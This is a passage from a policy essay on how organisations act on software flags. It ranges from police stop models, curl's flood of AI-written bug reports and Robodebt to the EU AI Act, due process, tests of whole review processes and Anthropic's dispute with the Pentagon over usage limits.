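A much simpler rule worked almost as well. An officer would add three points for a suspicious object, one for a suspicious bulge and one for the sights or sounds of a crime, then compare the total with a cutoff for the area. Officers using this rule would have found half the weapons with 8% of the stops. "Furtive movements", a common reason for stopping people, earned no points because they didn't help predict who had a weapon.

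This was a retrospective simulation, and no officer used the model on the street. The model ranked only people whom officers had already decided to stop, so Goel and colleagues propose it as a second requirement. An officer would first have to be suspicious in the usual way, and the model's output would then have to support the stop. The model could therefore prevent a stop but never initiate one, unlike software that generates candidates.

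Officers might adapt to such a rule, though. They fill in the form after the stop, and if a "suspicious object" earned three points, they could start reporting more of them. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) raises a related objection, that some recorded reasons for a stop may be stand-ins for racial discrimination. A model trained on those reasons could repeat the discrimination. In the simulation, however, the racial imbalance shrank. Black people made up 61% of all weapon stops but 44% of the most promising tenth.

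The remaining stops might still rest on weak evidence. A later model, in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, estimated that even the riskiest people stopped had only about a 10% chance of carrying a weapon.

### Starting from the crime

Bambauer (2015), in *The Lost Nuance of Big Data Policing*, argues that searching many people's data can narrow suspicion. In 2010, Quartavious Davis took part in armed robberies at six businesses around Miami. The government later obtained 67 days of his phone's location records without a warrant, including about 60 days on which he committed no robberies. Bambauer suggests that police could instead have asked phone companies which customers were near three of the robberies within an hour of each. They would have learned nothing about Davis's other movements and very little about anyone else.

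Suppose the area has two million phones and one in 1,000 was near any given robbery. A search for one robbery returns 2,000 phones. If people's movements were unrelated, a search for two robberies would return about two innocent customers, and a search for three would probably return none. Real movements are related, so a delivery driver could easily turn up at all three. (These numbers are invented.)

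Bambauer sees several protections in this approach. Police can't begin with a person they already dislike and look for evidence to fit. The results may clear an innocent suspect, and a long list of names would show police that being near the robberies is weaker evidence than they had thought.

The face recognition search that led police to Christopher Gatlin also started from a crime, but it relied on resemblance alone. Bambauer's search combines several facts that are closer to independent. It also gives police a lead they still need to check, since a phone's presence near three robberies doesn't show who was carrying it.

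### A flood of bug reports

The software project curl has kept its standard despite receiving many flags that took little effort to produce, though this has put some strain on the people who check them. curl is a free program for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and other devices. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, credits the scheme with 87 confirmed flaws, for which it paid more than $100,000.

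The share of reports to curl that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025, largely because people were sending in plausible but wrong reports written by AI. Stenberg, who founded curl, tried asking people to declare their use of AI, banning offenders and shaming them in public, according to the free-software news site LWN. These measures didn't work well enough, and the project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

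Ending the payments reduced the number of flags without changing what counted as a vulnerability. A month later, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flow of reports had "dried out substantially". The project had also moved its reporting to another website, which may have discouraged some people from reporting.

The reports soon returned, and this time most were good. By May, curl was getting more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate. *High-Quality Chaos*, daily.dev's summary of another post by Stenberg, puts the confirmed share back at 15–16%. In October, about ten reports a day arrived for a while. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the maintainers responded by handling minor flaws in public, where outsiders can help assess them.

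Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes how an Anthropic service that scans free software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once in November. The maintainers accepted five (11%) and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. One report had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. Stenberg attributes the low acceptance rate partly to the project's own "higher requirements". The maintainers therefore seem to have raised their standard, although they were receiving far more flags than before.

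They have good reason to check, because a bad fix would damage their own program and each accepted vulnerability requires a patch and a public warning. But the checking is exhausting. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* in May that he spent almost all his days on these reports and was worried about his teammates. If they burn out, the project may not be able to keep its standard.

### Holding a card payment

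When a bank's software flags a card payment, the bank may hold the payment and text the customer to ask whether it is hers. The flag is often the only evidence, so the standard for a hold is low. This low standard does little harm because the customer knows the answer and can reply at once.

Suppose the payment is for £400 and a needless text costs the customer £1 worth of annoyance. If the hold saves the full £400 whenever the payment is fraudulent, the threshold for holding is 1/401, or about 0.25%. The bank should send the text even if 49 flags in 50 are wrong, because it causes £49 of annoyance to prevent a £400 theft. (The amounts are invented.)

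The calculation changes if the customer can't answer. Someone abroad with no phone signal might be unable to pay for a hotel room, a much bigger loss than £1. The calculation also doesn't apply to account closures or HMRC's suspensions, because the people affected couldn't clear themselves immediately.

### Four conditions

Four conditions could help explain why some of these organisations kept a high standard, or did little harm with a low one, while others did a lot of damage.

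| Case | Who pays for a false positive? | Is the number of actions limited? | Can the action be undone? | Do errors come back to the decision-maker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish breast screening | The woman, and the clinic that does the extra tests | Loosely, because the programme monitors recalls | Mostly | Yes, including missed cancers |
| curl | Mainly the maintainers | No | Usually, in a later release | Yes |
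| Card-payment hold | The customer, briefly | No | Within minutes | Yes, as soon as she replies |
| Cigna's denials | The patient | No | On appeal | Rarely, since few patients appeal |
| Robodebt | The recipient, and years later the government | No | Only in part, years later | Yes, but officials carried on |
| HMRC's first rollout | The family | No | For most, within weeks | Yes, but slowly |
| Strikes in Gaza | The people attacked and those near them | No | No | Often not |

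Being able to undo an action doesn't seem to keep the standard up. HMRC could restore a payment, yet it still dropped its payroll check. Reversibility limits the damage from a mistake, which makes a lower standard easier to justify.

A limit on the number of actions isn't essential, since curl and the banks don't have one. It might still help an organisation that is too eager to act, because the organisation would have to choose which flags to act on, as Australian officials did before Robodebt. But a limit can fail if staff treat it as a quota and fill it with weak cases.

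Two factors distinguish the cases better: who does the extra work when a flag is wrong, and whether the people who act on flags learn of their errors. The Swedish clinic does the follow-up tests on the women it recalls, so a careless recall makes more work for its own staff, and they learn the result. But an institution may still act on thin evidence if missing a case would hurt it more than a false positive, as with banks that close accounts because they fear fines more than losing customers. Feedback also achieves little if managers ignore it, as Australian officials did when the tribunal set aside debts based on averaged income.

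The evidence for this pattern is only suggestive, because it comes from seven cases with known outcomes and the organisations also differ in other ways, such as the training of flag reviewers.

### Is the software only carrying out a policy?

The rival explanation is that savings targets or war aims lower the standard, and the software is only the means of carrying out that decision. This fits several of the worst cases. The Australian government wanted A$1.7 billion in savings from the package that included Robodebt, and Israeli commanders had already allowed officers to endanger more civilians per strike when the army approved general use of Lavender's list.

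Pressure to act can also lead people to act on weak grounds without any flagging software. In *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform*, Mummolo reports that many New York officers said they could be punished for making too few stops. Annual stops rose by 603% between 2002 and 2011, to almost 700,000.

The aim doesn't explain everything, though, because the standard can fall while the aim stays the same. HMRC had the same aim in its pilot and its rollout, but it dropped the payroll check for the rollout because it lacked experienced staff. The promise of large savings may have made HMRC less willing to wait for those staff, but the shortage of people able to check flags caused much of the harm. The American radiologists in Fenton's study also had no savings target that would explain their extra recalls.

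In New York, weapon stops fell sharply in 2012, possibly because supervisors had relaxed their demands as criticism grew. The share of these stops that turned up a weapon hardly changed. If the demands had been the whole problem, that share should have risen, because officers would have dropped their weakest stops first.

On 5 March 2013, the department ordered officers to give their supervisors a written explanation of every stop at the end of each shift. The share of stops for suspected weapons that found one immediately rose by one to five percentage points, from an average of about 3.5%. Several of the six officers Mummolo interviewed described the order as a sign that supervisors were now looking for mistakes.

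The test is imperfect, because nobody knows for certain why stops fell in 2012. There is no clear evidence that the order reduced racial disparities, and police found fewer weapons in later years, though it is hard to separate the order's effect from those of court rulings and a new mayor. But the immediate effect is unusually clear. From the day of the order, officers made far fewer weapon stops but found a weapon in about as many of them as before, so the stops they gave up had hardly ever turned one up.

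## What can lawmakers, agencies and AI suppliers do?

The 2013 New York order required officers to explain the grounds for each stop to someone who could object. Most law on automated decisions instead limits how much of a decision an organisation may leave to a machine, and seldom specifies how strong the evidence must be.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their account, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must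 include suitable safeguards.

An organisation could try to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) makes that harder. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

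A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice ruled that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, SCHUFA wouldn't have owed OQ an explanation because it hadn't decided anything, and the bank couldn't have given her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

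If Dana's agency were in the EU and sent a notice for nearly every claim that scored above 70, the flag would probably count as the decision, even though an investigator had clicked the button. It probably wouldn't if investigators cleared two-thirds of the flags. The ruling doesn't settle where the line falls between these two cases. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection regulator immediately saw that the ruling could affect AI more widely, because organisations often use AI to prepare decisions in the same way.

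Article 22 doesn't set a standard of evidence, though. A parliament could authorise automatic debt notices based on a wage match alone, as long as it added safeguards such as a right to contest them. Police work falls under a separate EU directive.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to loosen Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the talks finish.

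### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for human review of AI output. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits. *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override or stop them, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell people when AI helps make decisions about them.

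These duties address reviewers' deference to AI better than their lack of time. An agency could train Dana's investigator well, warn her about automation bias and still give her 20 seconds per file. A regulator might decide that 20 seconds isn't "effective" oversight or that she lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum time or ratio of reviewers to flags.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two trained people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and immigration authorities if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. Two people comparing the same two photographs may also make the same mistake. The rule might not have helped Monia Indge even if it had applied in Britain, since Facewatch says the mistake came after the match.

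The Act separately forbids police who search recorded images from making any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match. This would rule out an arrest based on a match alone. It might not have protected Christopher Gatlin, because police could also point to a witness.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards companies need to comply weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The law firm Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, the 2030 date was for systems already on the market, so an agency with existing software may have more than three years left.

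The Act will still have two gaps after these dates. It exempts military and national security uses, and its definition of AI probably excludes simple matching by rules that people wrote. Software like Robodebt's, or HMRC's comparison of claimants with airline records, would then fall outside the Act no matter how many people it affected.

### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's liberty or property without due process, and courts treat benefits that someone is legally entitled to as a kind of property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could end welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let officials stop disability benefits before a full hearing and told courts to weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the current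 procedure and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

This resembles the earlier calculation about phoning Dana's employer, except that a court would count all of Dana's loss, not just the tenth that the agency feels. Software that makes a check cheaper therefore strengthens the argument that due process requires the check. The agency could reply that its long queue makes every check expensive. But if a court accepted this, the agency could excuse itself from checking by producing too many flags.

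In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's supreme court ruled that people whose money the state had taken using MiDAS could seek damages for a violation of due process under the state constitution. The $20 million settlement followed, roughly a decade after the first false accusations. In 2017, a federal judge let Houston teachers take a due process claim to trial because they could not check the secret formula behind scores that could get them fired. The school district then settled.

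Due process binds only the government. A patient whose insurer rejects a claim in 1.2 seconds, or a bar owner whose bank closes his account, has to rely on other laws.

### Australia's unfinished reforms

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in government services and a body to monitor and audit those decisions. More than three years later, Australia has not established either.

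The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In July 2026 the government put the Attorney-General in charge of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced her own bill, which her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* presents as a way to prevent another Robodebt. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would carry out both recommendations and require transparency, human oversight and rights of review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* records no progress since she introduced it. A news article on Chaney's website (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own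 safeguards.

Some smaller changes are under way. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026), which drafts the government's bills, warns departments that Senate committees will examine any bill that lets software make decisions that require judgement. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with software. LSJ, a legal journal, reports that the privacy regulator has been preparing guidance on this kind of transparency. Mia could learn from a privacy policy that software calculates debts, but not that it had averaged her wages.

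Australia is restarting some automated penalties. Its targeted compliance framework penalises people on unemployment payments who don't meet their obligations. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the government began suspending the harshest penalties more than two years ago because of software errors and failures to apply the law properly. In October 2026 the responsible department confirmed that these penalties would resume, with changes to the software and better guidance and training. Advocates for claimants object that the government hasn't shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

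### A right to test the software

If Dana were told that her score was 74 because of a wage mismatch, she would understand the flag but still have no way to prove it wrong. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that people need "evidentiary rights" to check what data the software used, compare their treatment with that of similar people, and test what would change the result.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had reached an outcome. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or settled for $50,000 or more in 101 of 109 cases (93%), compared with one of 11 cases for people who obtained none. The quality of the organisation's explanation made almost no difference. People lost all four cases in which they got a detailed explanation but no evidence.

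These figures are weak support for the claim that access to evidence wins cases. Stewart acknowledges that the pattern almost certainly reflects selection, since lawyers drop cases they can't prove and claimants with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One person coded all the cases. A case could also count as having partial access if the claimants made a specific, testable claim about the system, so some cases may have been coded as having access because their claims were good. Six claims against internet platforms failed despite full access, because American law shields platforms from liability for what users post.

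Under Stewart's proposal, a person could ask, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to try up to 50 altered versions of her case on the model that judged it. If a change that shouldn't matter reversed the outcome or moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points, the organisation would have to justify the difference. Stewart gives the example of Maria, an invented 58-year-old job applicant who scores 0.42 when the cutoff is 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. She could use this result in an appeal, and the employer wouldn't have to reveal how its model works.

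Under Robodebt, a test like this would have let Mia replace the averaged A$500 with her real earnings in each fortnight. Her A$3,200 debt would have vanished, showing that the averaging had caused it. Dana would learn less from such a test. Removing the October payment might bring her score below 70, but she would still need the payslip to show that it was holiday pay. For fraud detection and national security, which include most of the systems that flag people for punishment, Stewart would give access only through licensed representatives or regulators, presumably because fraudsters could otherwise learn how to avoid a flag.

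A right to test also leaves the burden on the flagged person. Stewart estimates that about 4% of American consumers dispute their credit records each year and expects similar demand for testing. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. If so few people use the right, most wrongful decisions will stand unless one person's test leads a regulator to correct everybody's case.

### Does requiring a human reviewer help?

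*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government software, and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring a reviewer can then make things worse, because it reassures the public about a faulty tool and shifts the blame for its errors to front-line staff. HMRC's temporary staff were in that position when they approved suspensions with little to review.

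However, reviewers sometimes do well. Swedish radiologists cleared most of the women whom the software rated most suspicious. Even poor review may be better than none. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when staff took some part, though staff may have received different kinds of cases.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, add that a person may be involved in a decision for reasons other than catching errors, such as giving the affected person a hearing or slowing the process down. They want lawmakers to specify the reviewer's job and equip the reviewer to do it. A clerk who can't cancel Dana's notice can give her a hearing but can't protect her from a mistake.

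These replies limit Green's objection more than they refute it. Green would require agencies to justify using the software at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before starting. The proposal doesn't call for removing people. These requirements seem right, and they are demanding. The radiologists would pass because researchers measured what they did, but most of the welfare agencies would fail because nobody tested whether their staff could spot a wrong flag.

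### Rules aimed at the standard

An agency can also adopt rules that affect the effective standard more directly. Organisations have tried several such rules, but rarely in a way that isolates their effect.

| Rule | Who has tried something like it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on new cases | HMRC, after its restart | Almost half of the people in closed enquiries were ineligible, but HMRC changed other things too |
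| Minimum review time | No clear example | Unknown |
| Notice before action | Robodebt; HMRC, after its restart | Failed under Robodebt; too early to judge at HMRC |
| Independent evidence | HMRC's payroll check; Detroit police | The payroll check cleared 22% of the people suspended in the first rollout; Detroit's results are unknown |
| Published hit rates | Chicago's inspector general, for gunshot alerts | Exposed how few alerts led to evidence of a gun crime; the city ended the system three years later |
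| New risk assessment after a change | Canada requires one | No measured effect on errors |

A cap works best if an agency bases it on the time a proper check takes. If a check takes half an hour, for example, the office with 60 reviewer-hours a day should open no more than 120 cases a day. It can raise the cap when it hires people or makes the check faster, but not because more flags have arrived. HMRC's cap also makes mistakes much easier to correct, because they affect a few dozen families a week rather than thousands. The drawback is that some true cases wait or go unexamined.

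Requiring a reviewer to record a particular check and its result would be better than setting a minimum review time. She can meet a minimum time by leaving the file open without reading it, and the requirement wastes her time if the software has already fetched the payslip. A record such as "Called the employer, who confirmed holiday pay" is harder to fake, and a supervisor can phone the same employer to verify it.

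Notice before action lets people correct mistakes that the agency can't see, but how well it protects them depends on what the agency does when they don't reply. Under Robodebt, the department then used the averaged figure. A safer rule would not count silence as evidence, so the agency would have to investigate or close the case. An agency might reasonably object that dishonest claimants would then ignore its letters, but it could still ask their employers, as Australia did before Robodebt.

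Requiring independent evidence raises the standard most directly, because it sets the minimum that every case must contain. The rule needs to define "independent", or officers will count a witness who noticed the same resemblance as the software as independent evidence. It also needs to be enforced by somebody outside the team. Many American police departments had such a rule for face matches and broke it, and leaders can quickly relax a rule, as Israel's army reportedly did for Lavender's predictions.

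Published hit rates would help outsiders notice a problem, but an overall average can hide it. Suppose Dana's agency sends 1,600 notices and 95% are correct, so 80 are wrong. If 64 of those mistakes are among the 160 notices with the least evidence, 40% of that weakest tenth are wrong, while almost 99% of the rest are correct. The agency should publish a separate rate for its weakest cases, measured by checking a random sample of them. It should also follow one group of cases until nearly all have closed, because early figures can mislead, as HMRC's did.

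A requirement to reassess risk is useful only if the right changes trigger it. Canada's federal government requires departments to update a published impact assessment when an automated system's functions or scope change. Under the EU's AI Act, Cooley notes, a significant change in design can bring an older system under the full rules. HMRC's most damaging change might not have triggered either rule, because it moved a human check and did not alter the matching software. A better trigger would cover changes to any part of the process, including who does the checks, when they do them, which population the agency searches and what happens when nobody replies.

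### Testing a model and testing a process

A company that supplies a general AI model can measure how often the model is right, but it learns little from this about how many people its customers will wrongly act against. Suppose a model reads benefit files and correctly classifies 95% of overpaid claims and 95% of correct ones. In Dana's agency, where 2% of the 100,000 claims are overpaid, it would correctly flag 1,900 claims and wrongly flag 4,900, so only 28% of its flags would be right.

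The number of wrongful notices then depends on the review. If investigators keep all the correct flags and catch 90% of the wrong ones, the agency sends 490 wrongful notices and 79% of its notices are correct. If they have only 20 seconds per file and catch 20% of the wrong ones, it sends 3,920 wrongful notices and 33% are correct. The model scores 95% in both cases. (The numbers are invented.)

In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that tests of AI for military targeting should cover the model together with its data, its interface, the people who use it, the chain of command and the pace of work. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey is a scholar of international law. They point out that companies mostly test models in static, controlled settings, which don't show how officers behave under time pressure and under orders.

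For a welfare agency, such a test might go as follows:

1. Take files from the population the agency will really search, including those with old or incomplete records.
2. Mix in flags that the testers know to be wrong, and block any real action on them.
3. Have the usual staff review them at the volume expected on a busy day.
4. Give other reviewers the same files without the flags, to see how much a flag sways them.
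5. Follow a sample of real cases until somebody knows the truth, including cases that nobody appealed.
6. Repeat the test whenever the agency changes the model, the staff, the population or the order of the checks.

Testing reviewers with planted wrong flags needn't be expensive. If testers plant 200 and reviewers approve 20, the true approval rate for such flags is probably between 6% and 15%, which is precise enough to distinguish careful review from automatic approval. It is difficult to make the planted flags as tempting to approve as real ones. Reviewers who know about the test may also be more careful than usual, but if the agency keeps planting flags all year, that extra care becomes an advantage.

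The Swedish breast-screening trial tested a whole process in this sense, because it counted recalls and cancers instead of relying only on the software's score. The Pentagon's published evidence is much narrower. According to Shoker and Dorsey, its civilian-protection centre says it built a layer of information about civilians for Maven, and that an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an army exercise. They object that nobody has independently verified this, and that a faster check isn't necessarily more accurate. The centre's staff fell from about 40 to nine during 2025.

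If the 97% figure held up outside the exercise, there would be less excuse for skipping checks. The two-hour check suggested earlier for each site in Iran would take less than four minutes, and checking 1,000 sites would take 60 hours of work. Shoker and Dorsey argue that when technology makes more precautions feasible, it can raise the legal standard for judging an attack.

A supplier can't run most of these tests alone, because it doesn't control the customer's staff and may have no access to classified work. But it could make testing a condition of sale for high-stakes uses, publish error rates at realistic base rates, and design its product to record how long reviewers take and how often they disagree with the model. Such terms would matter for customers like New Zealand's ACC, which uses a general model to flag claims for suspension.

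### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also restrict what customers do with a model. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, got into a contract dispute over such limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person choosing the target. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

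Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law hasn't caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a vast scale. Surden's point about court files therefore applies to analysis as well as access. On weapons, Amodei argued that today's models aren't reliable enough to choose targets by themselves. The Pentagon answered that law and policy already covered both surveillance and weapons, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto over lawful military operations.

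When Anthropic didn't give way, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work. Anthropic challenged this in two courts, with conflicting results. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that on 13 October the company requested a rehearing. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

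Other suppliers accepted different terms. At the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that allows all lawful uses. The company said the agreement also rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Elon Musk's xAI agreed to any lawful use. A customer with several capable models to choose from can avoid the strictest supplier, so a limit that only one company insists on may affect who gets the contract more than what the military does.

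### Tools that only recommend

Shoker and Dorsey think these "red lines" set a remarkably low bar. Companies rule out extreme cases, such as weapons that operate without a human, while their models already help to select, rank and validate targets for people to approve. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would have allowed the strike on the school in Minab, for example, because by the Pentagon's account commanders decided on every strike. Limits on domestic surveillance also don't cover foreigners abroad.

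OpenAI's third limit comes closest to addressing the problem of cheap flagging, but its effect depends on what counts as an automated decision. Cigna's doctors signed every denial. If a signature makes a decision human, the limit would permit a system like Cigna's. Suppliers could borrow the test from SCHUFA and treat a model's recommendation as an automated decision if customers follow it in almost all cases. To apply that test, they would need to know how often customers reject the model's recommendations, which an army is unlikely to tell them.

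### Who should set the limits?

There is a good argument that officials should make these rules. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a company might change its terms for commercial reasons or withdraw its product during a war. It also can't know enough about a particular strike or benefit claim to judge the evidence. Shoker and Dorsey also put the main burden on states. A state should have to show that it can use a system lawfully before it does so, and companies should disclose what is needed to verify this.

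But officials chose the lower standard in several of the worst cases. Australian officials concealed the averaging from Cabinet, and the Pentagon weakened its own civilian-harm team before the war in Iran. "Any lawful purpose" is a weak limit when the law doesn't specify how much checking a flag needs, or when the same officials decide what counts as lawful. A supplier also knows some things better than its customers do, such as how often its model makes mistakes on unfamiliar data. It has no duty to sell a product for a job the product can't do.

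A supplier's refusal is useful as a stopgap, but it can't replace a rule made in public. Legislatures could require an agency to show test results for its whole process before it acts on flags, and again after any major change, and have an outside body check those results. For military systems, that body would need security clearance and access to rejected targets as well as approved ones. The Pentagon has not published its investigation of Minab, which is a reason not to leave the checking to the organisation that carried out the strike.
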